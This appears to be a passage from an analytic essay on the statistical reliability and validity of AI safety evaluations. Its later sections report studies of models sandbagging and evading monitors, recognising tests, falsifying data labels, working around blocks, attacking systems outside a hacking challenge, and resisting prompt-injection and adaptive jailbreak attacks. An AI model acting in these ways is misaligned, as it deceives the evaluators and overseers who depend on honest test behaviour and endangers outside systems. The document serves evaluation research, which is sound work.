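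The curve would drop to zero for any list. Each draw is made without replacement, so when n = N, every draw is the whole list and every score is the same. If S is the standard deviation of the item scores, the typical distance from the full list's score is

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}$$

Survey statisticians call the second factor (strictly, its square) the finite population correction. It is appropriate when the list is the whole population, as in a survey of a town with 200 residents. In a safety test, the 200 items are themselves a sample, and the correction removes exactly the error that the tester wants to know about. For a failure rate of 30% and a list of 200 items:

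| Items drawn | Typical distance from the full list's score | Typical distance from the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 150 | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 190 | 0.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 0 points | 3.2 points |

A list of 40 items would produce a curve of the same shape, reaching zero at 40, even though its score would have a standard error of 7.2 points.

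The curve is still useful at n = N/2, where the formula reduces to S/√N, the standard error of the full list's score. A tester can therefore read the curve at that point and ignore the rest. Splitting the list at random into two halves gives the same information, since the typical gap between the halves' scores is twice the standard error of the full list's score. If the items come in families, each family has to stay in one half.

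### How wide an interval should be

Bootstrap intervals don't have this flaw because the tester draws items with replacement. Some items appear more than once and others not at all, so the scores still vary when each draw is as large as the list.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, used bootstrap intervals to justify the size of a 200-question jailbreak test. They resampled between 10 and 200 questions, 1,000 times at each size. At 200 questions, the 95% interval was 6.2 points wide on average across ten attack methods.

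A yes/no failure rate of 30% on 200 items has an interval 12.7 points wide, about twice as wide as GuidedBench's. Most of the difference is probably due to GuidedBench's low success rates. The ten methods averaged between 0.4% and 29%, and yes/no verdicts at those rates would give an average width of about 8 points. The rest probably comes from the grading. Each GuidedBench question has a checklist of 4.3 points on average, and an answer is scored by the share of those points it contains. Such partial scores vary less than verdicts of 0 or 1 with the same average. For example, if question scores were spread evenly between 0% and 60%, the average would still be 30%, but the interval would be only 4.8 points wide. Other testers therefore can't assume that 200 yes/no items will give an interval of 6 points.

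Returns do diminish beyond about 100 questions, as the paper also argues, but there is no natural stopping point, because the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n at every size. Doubling a test from 100 to 200 items narrows the interval by 29%, and so does doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000.

Its better argument is that attack methods typically differ by more than 10 points, which 200 questions can detect. In the main results, 22 of the 45 pairs of methods differ by that much. But methods next to each other in the ranking differ by at most 6.5 points, and the closest two differ by only 0.1. With 200 questions, the test can separate strong attacks from weak ones but can't reliably rank all ten.

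### Stable rankings and stable levels

Many testers care more about the order of the models than about their scores, so they check whether subsamples rank the models the same way. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, did this for language models that moderate content by deciding whether to flag a text as unsafe. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets. At about 100 items per dataset, the ranking of five models by macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless items) was already stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99.

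Among five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers Spearman's rank correlation from 1 to 0.9, so an average of 0.99 would mean a swap in about one subsample in ten. These models are easy to rank by macro-F1, since neighbours differ by 3 to 20 points. A second ranking, by how far each model's confidence was from its accuracy, reached only 0.95 at about 150 items, or a swap in about half the subsamples. Two models had almost identical errors (0.195 and 0.197), so they probably kept changing places. Adding a sixth model with a macro-F1 close to another's would make the macro-F1 ranking less stable too, even if the test stayed the same.

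A ranking can be stable while the scores behind it are far off. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) cut 15 capability benchmarks to 35% of their items, favouring items on which larger models beat smaller ones. The order of the models hardly changed (Kendall's tau averaged 0.93, where 1 means identical order). But the top model's average score rose from 69% to 92%, and the score of one of the weakest fell from 29% to 15%. Similarly, a stricter grading prompt in a safety test could add 10 points to every model's failure rate without changing the ranking.

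The 0.93 comes from comparing the reduced benchmarks with the full ones. When Qian and colleagues compared random subsamples with each other, the average tau was 0.69, which means about 15% of model pairs changed order from one subsample to the next. The second comparison is a better test of whether a ranking has settled, because each full benchmark contains its reduced version, which makes some agreement inevitable.

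Scores can also settle before the ranking does. Suppose two models have true failure rates of 10.0% and 10.2%. If each is tested on a separate list of 3,600 items, both scores have a standard error of about 0.5 points. That is precise enough for most purposes, but the test would put the models in the wrong order 39% of the time. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take more than 120,000 items per model, and a difference of 0.2 points rarely justifies testing on that many items.

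In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) compute a safety score from a model's internal activations, without generating any answers. They report that the score ranks more than 40 models much as attack-based testing does, using less than 1% of the tokens. The method could be useful for screening, but its agreement with attack-based testing doesn't show how often a model fails, or whether either ranking would change with more prompts.

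*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measures safety from activations, and its score tracked safety levels more closely than it ranked models. Across six variants of Google's Gemma model, the score had a correlation of 0.994 with the share of harmful requests that the variant did not comply with, but a rank correlation of only 0.771, with an interval from 0 to 1. Ordinary correlation depends on the size of the differences, so a few variants that are much less safe than the rest can make it very high even when the others are in the wrong order.

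The score depends on a "refusal direction", which is the difference between a model's average activations on 11 harmful prompts and on 11 harmless ones. Across five prompt configurations for a Llama model, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.939, equivalent to an angle of about 20 degrees. They were close, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always about 90 degrees apart. But the direction is only one part of the calculation, which uses a steep S-shaped curve to produce a score from 0 to 100. Near the middle of the scale, a change of 0.04 in the input to that curve moves the score by 5 points, so a tester checking whether the score has settled has to recompute the score itself with each set of prompts.

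### Changing the source of the items

Resampling can't show what would happen with different items. Leaving out one source or category at a time can at least show whether a result depends on any one of them. When Hu dropped each of the seven datasets in turn, the macro-F1 ranking never changed, so no single dataset was responsible for it. However, each of these rankings shares six datasets with the original, which limited how much they could differ, and an eighth dataset might still produce a different ranking.

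The same check can reveal more about score levels. If one of seven equally weighted datasets has a failure rate 35 points above the rest, dropping it lowers the average by 5 points. This check exposes categories like HarmBench's copyright requests, which caused most of the disagreement between Zhang's grading prompts.

Hu also repeated 25 combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds, and no error rate had a standard deviation above 1.2 points. This is weak evidence that the benchmark is reliable, because the models always gave their most likely verdict, so changing the seed changed almost nothing.

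A second team can provide a stronger check by writing new items from the same specification without seeing the first list. With 200 items in each list and a failure rate of 30%, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a gap of up to 9 points could easily be due to chance. A larger gap suggests that the specification leaves too many choices to the writer, or that the developer trained the model on the first list.

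One new list gives only one comparison. Five writers with 40 items each would give a better idea of how much the writer affects the score. Chance alone would still make their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points, which would hide small differences between writers.

The tester can also predict the score on a larger set of new items before running it, which tests the error bars as well as the score. From 200 items with a 30% failure rate, the 95% prediction interval for the score on 2,000 new items extends about 6.7 points either side of 30%. One correct prediction proves little. Out of 20 independent predictions with 95% intervals, about one should miss. Five or more would miss by chance only about once in 400 times, so that many misses would mean the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because the items are related. Biroli made the same kind of prediction for attempts instead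 of items, forecasting 10,000 attempts from 100 perturbed copies of each request.

### Equivalence tests

Small tests often miss real differences, so testers who find no significant difference between two scores are often wrong to conclude that the score is stable. With two lists of 200 items each and a 30% failure rate, the comparison would miss a true difference of 5 points about four times out of five.

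An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would make no practical difference to the decision, and then computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap between the two scores. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides, the tester can conclude that the true difference is smaller than the margin, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. (The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, at 5% each.)

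If the margin is 5 points and each of the two lists has 200 items, the interval extends 7.5 points either side of the observed gap, so even identical scores would fail the test. An 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference requires about 1,440 items per list. Using the same items in both conditions reduces this number, but only when the check concerns something other than the items, such as the grading prompt.

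A tester has to set the margin before seeing the data, because anyone who has seen the interval can always choose a margin slightly wider than it. The margin should depend on the decision the score will inform. If a developer will release a model only when its failure rate is below 5%, and the current score is 3%, a margin of 5 points is too wide to show whether the model meets that limit.

### SimpleAudit's three checks

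A score can pass a stability check without measuring anything relevant, so *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. They are for organisations that have to compare models before a labelled safety test exists, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot. In the paper's tool, SimpleAudit, an "auditor" model questions the tested model over several turns, and a "judge" model grades each conversation on a five-level severity scale. The average grade becomes a score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. The paper tests the tool on eight Norwegian scenarios, with ten runs for each combination of models.

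The tool first has to detect a known difference between models. Gautam and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with altered versions whose refusal behaviour had been removed. With reliable auditors and judges, a random run of the normal model had an 89% to 100% chance of scoring higher than a random run of the altered one, where 50% would mean no separation. Removing refusal behaviour is an extreme change, so the result shows that the tool can detect a missing safety mechanism, but not that it can detect a slightly weaker one.

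Next, the tested model has to affect the score more than the auditor or the judge does. The researchers measured this with partial η², which compares the variance due to one factor with the variance that no factor explains. It was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures don't share a common total, but they convert to approximate shares of 38% for the tested model, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge, leaving 36% unexplained. The tested model still had the largest effect when the researchers left out the altered versions.

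The auditor is a bigger concern than the judge when comparing models. A lenient judge tends to raise every model's score, which largely cancels in a comparison, but changing the auditor can change the differences between models. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the normal models' scores almost disappeared. Gautam and colleagues therefore treat a test with a new auditor or judge as a new instrument that has to pass the checks again.

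Finally, the score has to be stable across runs. The researchers drew subsets of the ten runs and measured how far each subset's score was from the ten-run score. For the normal models, the typical distance fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, so they concluded that the ten-run score is stable to within about a point.

This appears to be the same flaw as in subsampling curves. Removing one run from ten moves the average by exactly one-ninth of that run's distance from the average, so any ten numbers would show the same ninefold fall, here from 8.3 to 0.92 points. A ten-run score for one scenario typically differs from that scenario's long-run average by closer to 2.8 points.

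Most of the paper's practical conclusions still hold after this correction. In a larger comparison with 36 scenarios, the Norwegian model Borealis scored 6 to 14 points higher than Gemma at three of the four model sizes. The researchers report standard deviations between runs of 4.4 and 5.0 points for the two largest Borealis models, so a score averaged over ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If Gemma's scores vary by a similar amount, differences of 6 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. The 0.8-point difference at the smallest size could easily be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge. These estimates don't include the uncertainty from the choice of the 36 scenarios.

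Gautam and colleagues also applied the three checks to Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, which scores conversations on 38 dimensions by default. All the dimensions stabilised by ten runs, but they point out that "a dimension that almost never fires has nothing to be unstable about". Such a dimension would fail the first check, because it gives the normal and altered models the same score.

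### Generalizability theory

SimpleAudit's second check shows which factors matter, but testers also need to know how much a larger test would help. They can estimate this with generalizability theory, the source of the coefficient Gringras used to ask whether one overall safety score could be reliable. They split the variation in scores into parts due to the models, the tasks, other test conditions, and combinations of these, then calculate how reliable a test of any given size would be.

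Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks for AI agents, covering tasks such as programming and web browsing. The same model can do better or worse depending on its scaffold. For a test with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking of models is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

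Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from particular models doing better on particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from particular models doing better with particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would get if averaged over all such tasks and scaffolds.

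As the number of tasks grows without limit, the two terms containing $n_i$ vanish:

$$\lim_{n_i \to \infty} E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

Adding tasks doesn't shrink the scaffold term, so reliability can't reach 1 unless the number of scaffolds also grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that $\sigma_M^2$ = 1, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ = 2, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ = 1 and $\sigma_{res}^2$ = 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67, while adding two scaffolds instead would raise it to 0.77.

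The real benchmarks behaved similarly. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding any number of tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.097. The nine benchmarks in their main dataset had 33 to 307 tasks each, but only two or three scaffolds.

The reliability of a ranking also depends on what it compares. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, because an advantage with one scaffold then counts as noise. For ranking models across many kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

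These are projections from a statistical model, and two or three scaffolds per benchmark give little evidence of how scaffolds vary in general. None of the tasks measured safety, so the figure of 0.097 doesn't apply to jailbreak tests, but the same formula can be used for them with wordings or graders in place of scaffolds.

Reliability also depends on which models are tested. If adding some much weaker models to the invented example raised $\sigma_M^2$ from 1 to 4, the reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds would rise from 0.64 to 0.87, although the test would be no better at separating the original models.

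The formula helps explain why the ranking of models often settles before their absolute scores do. It has no term for tasks that are harder for every model, or for scaffolds that help every model equally, because these don't change the ranking. A tester who needs an accurate failure rate has to include them, because they change the scores themselves.

### Choosing what to add

A tester can use the same approach to decide whether to spend the next part of the budget on items, attempts, wordings or graders:

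1. Define the target quantity, including k for an any-of-k rate, and the largest acceptable error.
2. Run a pilot that combines everything with everything else. For example, 50 items in five wordings with two attempts each give 500 answers, and grading them all with five prompts gives 2,500 verdicts.
3. Estimate the variance from each source. For wordings, this is the variance between the five averages, minus the part that noise in those averages would produce anyway.
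4. Divide each variance by the number of items, wordings, attempts or grading prompts that it is averaged over. The largest result shows where the error comes from.
5. Compare the reduction in error from each possible addition with its cost, choose the best one, and recalculate.
6. When the expected error is small enough, confirm the score on fresh items with an equivalence test.

For example, the earlier model that fails on 20% of attempts had variances of 0.08 for items, 0.0025 for wordings, 0.04 for their interaction and 0.0375 for attempts. Suppose that grading prompts add a variance of 0.0016, a standard deviation of 4 points, which is less than half the spread that Zhang's 12 prompts produced for DeepSeek V3. The tester starts with 200 items, one wording, one attempt and one grading prompt.

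| Design | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 200 | 7.0 points |
| Ten attempts per item | 2,000 | 6.9 points |
| 2,000 items | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| Five grading prompts on the same answers | 200 | 6.0 points |
| Five wordings, with 40 items in each | 200 | 5.4 points |
| Five wordings and five grading prompts | 200 | 4.0 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers barely reduces the error, because most of it comes from using a single wording and a single grading prompt. Varying both nearly halves the error without any extra answers from the tested model, although the tester has to write the wordings and run four more rounds of grading. The wordings are then the largest single source of error, but doubling them to ten would only reduce the standard error from 4.0 to 3.7 points. Increasing the list to 2,000 items would reduce it to 3.0, because more items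 also average out the interaction and the variation between attempts, but this would take ten times as many answers.

The pilot's estimates are rough. With only five wordings, the true standard deviation between wordings could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so choosing between two options with similar results isn't worth much thought. The calculation also doesn't account for any mistake that all the grading prompts share.

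A tester who only wants to compare two models should run the same calculation on the differences between their scores, because any effect the models share cancels out. Adding items may then be the best use of the budget.

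## What a stable score does not establish

A tester who follows this plan ends up with a score that barely moves as more data come in. Write μ for the number that the score is approaching and θ for the property that somebody wants to make a claim about, such as how often the model will help real criminals. The score's distance from that property is then

$$\text{score} - \theta = (\text{score} - \mu) + (\mu - \theta)$$

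More data brings the score closer to μ, and a convergence check measures how close it is. Neither gives any information about how far μ is from θ, because every item, attempt and resample comes from the procedure that produces μ. A score close to μ is reliable, but it is valid evidence for the claim only if μ is also close to θ.

The two numbers can differ because the procedure is biased or because the tester chose the wrong quantity to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a hypothetical test that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A simple program could grade that test perfectly, and the score would stabilize like any other.

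OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its Astra model, gives an example. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, with a 95% interval from 0.11% to 0.27%. That is unusually precise for a safety score, but in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as a test. Apollo also had only three days for testing. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

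### Items that don't match the claim

The same system card includes several tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. In one, an automated reviewer has just blocked an action, and the model fails if it retries the action or works around the block. Astra never failed this test. In another, the model fails if it looks for a way past a barrier such as an access-denied message. Astra failed that test 19% of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

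UK AISI ran a third test, using simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%, 95% interval 9.5% to 15.2%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%, 95% interval 0.1% to 1.4%). The intervals don't overlap, so more runs would not close the gap. A developer who had used only the automated-reviewer test would have had a stable score of zero.

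Test prompts can also make a model look less safe than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the models' failure rates ranged from 31% to 52%, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. One of those categories, adult content, included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering it would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Adding a thousand similar requests would give a more precise estimate of how often models answer mostly harmless questions.

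Capability tests often differ from real conditions in how difficult the task is. UK AISI warns that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. It treats Claude Mythos Preview's success on one of them as evidence that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once it has access.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how well researchers justify their choice of items and scores. They ran a keyword search on 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which left 2,189. Screening with a language model reduced these to 522, and manual checks left 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how it measured this, and what evidence supported its claims.

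| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |

The reviewers found that 47.8% of the definitions of what benchmarks measure were contested, including "harmlessness". Although 53.4% of the papers argued for their benchmark's validity, those arguments may be wrong, so that figure is not the share of benchmarks that are valid. Sampling error, which statistical tests address, got even less attention than validity.

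The review is only indirect evidence about safety scores. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the sample, and the search left out tests that companies released without peer review. Most papers had only one main reviewer. Reviewers assessed 46 papers twice, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.52, so the review's percentages are approximate.

### Models that recognise a test

Even items that match real use exactly can give a misleading score if the model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model.

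AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues also found a problem with the measure's validity. In a separate experiment with real-use conversations, all six judging models rated those involving Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The identity of the model in the conversation explained 11.25% of the variance in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none. If the real-use transcripts came mostly from Claude, every model would seem better at spotting tests, and adding more such transcripts would not correct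 this.

There is also evidence that models think about being tested unprompted. Apollo Research reports on its *Scheming research* page that Meta's Muse Spark, which it assessed in May 2026, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed up to then. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did.

Models may also recognise tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. For every model, a classifier could separate test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The classifiers may have detected some other difference between the two sets of prompts, so this result doesn't show that the models use the distinction.

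More items of the same kind can't reveal the problem. Suppose a model recognises a share w of the test items, fails on a share q of those, and fails on a share r of the rest. Its score approaches

$$\mu = wq + (1 - w)r$$

Suppose a model recognises 90% of test items as tests (w), and fails on 1% of those (q) and 10% of the rest (r). Its score settles at 1.9%, although it would fail 10% of the time in real use, where nothing looks like a test. A model that failed on 1.9% of items whether or not it recognised them would get the same score. With one attempt at each randomly drawn item, the two models would also produce the same standard errors and subsampling curves. To tell them apart, a tester has to change how recognisable the test is or examine the model's internal activity. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for giving outside testers the access they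 need to examine that activity.

Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions (quoted on the blog thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic suggests that the model may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. But noticing that a request looks staged may also help the model recognise misuse, in which case it would notice this in real use too. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reports only modest apparent effects on behaviour. These results give some reason to doubt that models score well mostly because they suspect they are being tested, although the suppression may have had little effect on awareness that the model didn't express.

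Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In UK AISI's hacking challenges, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified signs that it was. If Astra attacks only targets that it knows are fake, the 12% overstates the danger. However, models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so UK AISI is running further experiments.

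### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. It matters most for dangerous-capability tests, where a low score is reassuring. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed, because losing them would have interfered with a long-term goal. Apollo Research also found sandbagging in a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but reported low rates for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI says that Astra, when told to sandbag, seems able to evade monitors designed to detect it.

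If a model can solve 80% of a set of tasks but aims for 30%, its score will stay near 30% however often the test is rerun. Normal scores on other tests don't rule this out. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that leading models can do badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance. Crude sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can be detected. When researchers told Llama-3-8B to underperform on multiple-choice questions, it chose answers largely by their position, which a tester can expose by shuffling the options. But a more capable model could instead imitate the mistakes of a weaker model that was answering honestly.

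*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. Better prompting did not reliably restore the sandbaggers' performance, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. This training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. For a tester who only wants to know what the model can do, the higher score is the better estimate either way.

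### Weak elicitation

An honest model can also score below its ability if the tester gives it too little computing power, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. In a recent example, UK AISI measured cyber time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It calculated intervals for these horizons by resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times. Since every run had the same limit, resampling could not show what a longer run would have achieved.

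The institute later raised the limit to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the estimated horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The trend for leading models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because when the institute described the task suite in May, its longest task took people only 12 hours. But the original figure was clearly far too low an estimate of what the models could do with more computing power.

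Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. Adding long tasks under the same limit would mostly add failures and make the low score look more certain. The limit can also hide progress from one model to the next. In an earlier study with the testing company Irregular, UK AISI found that newer models kept improving as the token limit rose, while older ones improved less.

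More computing power doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. UK AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A tester can include the budget in a convergence check by raising it until further increases no longer let the model solve harder tasks. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. A plateau would show that computing power was no longer limiting the model's score, though better tools might still raise it.

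### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed list of attack prompts measures how well those prompts work, so its average success rate sets no upper limit on how often real attackers can succeed. Suppose a tester tries 500 disguises on every harmful request, and one always works while the other 499 never do. The success rate per attempt is 0.2%, and a million attempts would confirm it, but an attacker who finds the disguise that works can reuse it and succeed every time. Real attackers can use any prompt on the list and look for others, so with enough attempts they can do at least as well as the best prompt on it.

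OpenAI tests Astra with both fixed and adaptive attacks. In the adaptive tests, an attacking model reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns, and Astra passes only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI didn't use these attackers to train Astra, so Astra's resistance is less likely to be specific to their methods. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test.

Results also depend on who is attacking. OpenAI's automated attacker tried to redirect Astra with instructions hidden in outside content, and Astra resisted on 99.79% of queries. Gray Swan, a security company, used 1,810 attacks of the same general type from its own collection and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios. Extra attempts don't explain the whole difference, because if each query counts as one attempt, a 0.21% failure rate can't produce more than a 3.1%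 chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Gray Swan's attacks were probably more effective, and new attacks developed specifically for Astra might work better still.

Even an adaptive test covers only the attackers it includes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying the attacker's resources, information and constraints when defining what the test is meant to measure. The result then supports a claim such as "this kind of attacker succeeds on 5% of requests within 100 attempts", and readers can compare that attacker with the ones they are worried about.

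### What a comparison can still show

No test is perfectly valid, but a stable score can still help testers compare models, which is all that many decisions require. Testers can't tell whether one model is safer than another until sampling error is smaller than the difference between them. If a fixed procedure is wrong by the same amount for both models, the error cancels, as a constant grader offset does.

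OpenAI made such a comparison by simulating deployment of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, much as it had done with ChatGPT conversations. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. Monitor errors could make both counts wrong, but the gap between them is about 3.8 standard errors if the flags are independent, and most faults in the simulation affected both models.

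Evaluation awareness was an exception: Astra showed it in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This result is reassuring, but the exclusion accounts only for awareness that the models expressed.

The same reasoning makes Apollo's test more useful for comparing the two models. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra's rate was 0.17%. If Astra falsified labels as often as Sol when it didn't recognise the test, and never when it did, it would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to produce that rate. That is about twice the highest rate at which it expressed awareness. Unless Astra recognised nearly all the tests and often didn't mention it, awareness can't explain the whole difference. Astra was probably less inclined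 than Sol to falsify labels in this task, even though 0.17% is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in real use.

Both sides of a comparison also need the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of a Llama 2 model in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 answers per request and an older one scored 31% with a single answer. They also sent unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and the model failed at least once on 83% of the requests. That is close to the 88% that Chu and colleagues reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although the two studies used different graders.

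A fixed set of prompts can also favour newer models. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test uses prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says those models' lower scores are expected. A new model could score higher just because nobody had searched for prompts that defeat it. A fairer test would give the attacker the same amount of time to search for prompts that defeat each model.

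### Evidence from outside the test

Testers need different evidence for each way in which a stable score can mislead.

| Possible problem | Useful evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Items don't match the claim | Independent test sets, and expert checks of each item against the policy | Uses that no test writer thought of |
| The model recognises the test | Versions of the test that are harder to recognise, suppression of internal awareness, and rates in real use | Awareness that the model doesn't express |
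| The model sandbags | Training on correct answers, and trials of detection methods on models built to sandbag | Whether those models resemble ones that sandbag unprompted |
| Elicitation is weak | Larger budgets and better tools | Methods that nobody has tried |
| Attackers adapt | New attackers with a stated budget | Attackers with more skill or time |

Known contrasts, like the one in SimpleAudit's first check, show only that a score responds to large differences in the property.

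Predicting later behaviour is harder than producing a stable score. Apollo Research reports that its "precursor" tests had limited power to predict the results of its tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. More precise precursor scores would not necessarily have predicted those results better. OpenAI can compare its forecast for Astra with how often its staff's actual use of the model is flagged, but it cautions that the forecast does not directly measure safety for outside customers, who use the model differently.

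Incidents reveal failures that test writers might not have imagined. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that sets very difficult hacking tasks and places vulnerable systems outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, so the test detects the kind of behaviour that caused concern. Incident reports alone can't provide a failure rate, because they include only the failures that somebody noticed and rarely give the number of uses without a failure.

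Tests based on real incidents can still give different results. Astra never attacked the planted systems, but OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about other tasks. In UK AISI's hacking challenges, which were also based on real cases, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs.
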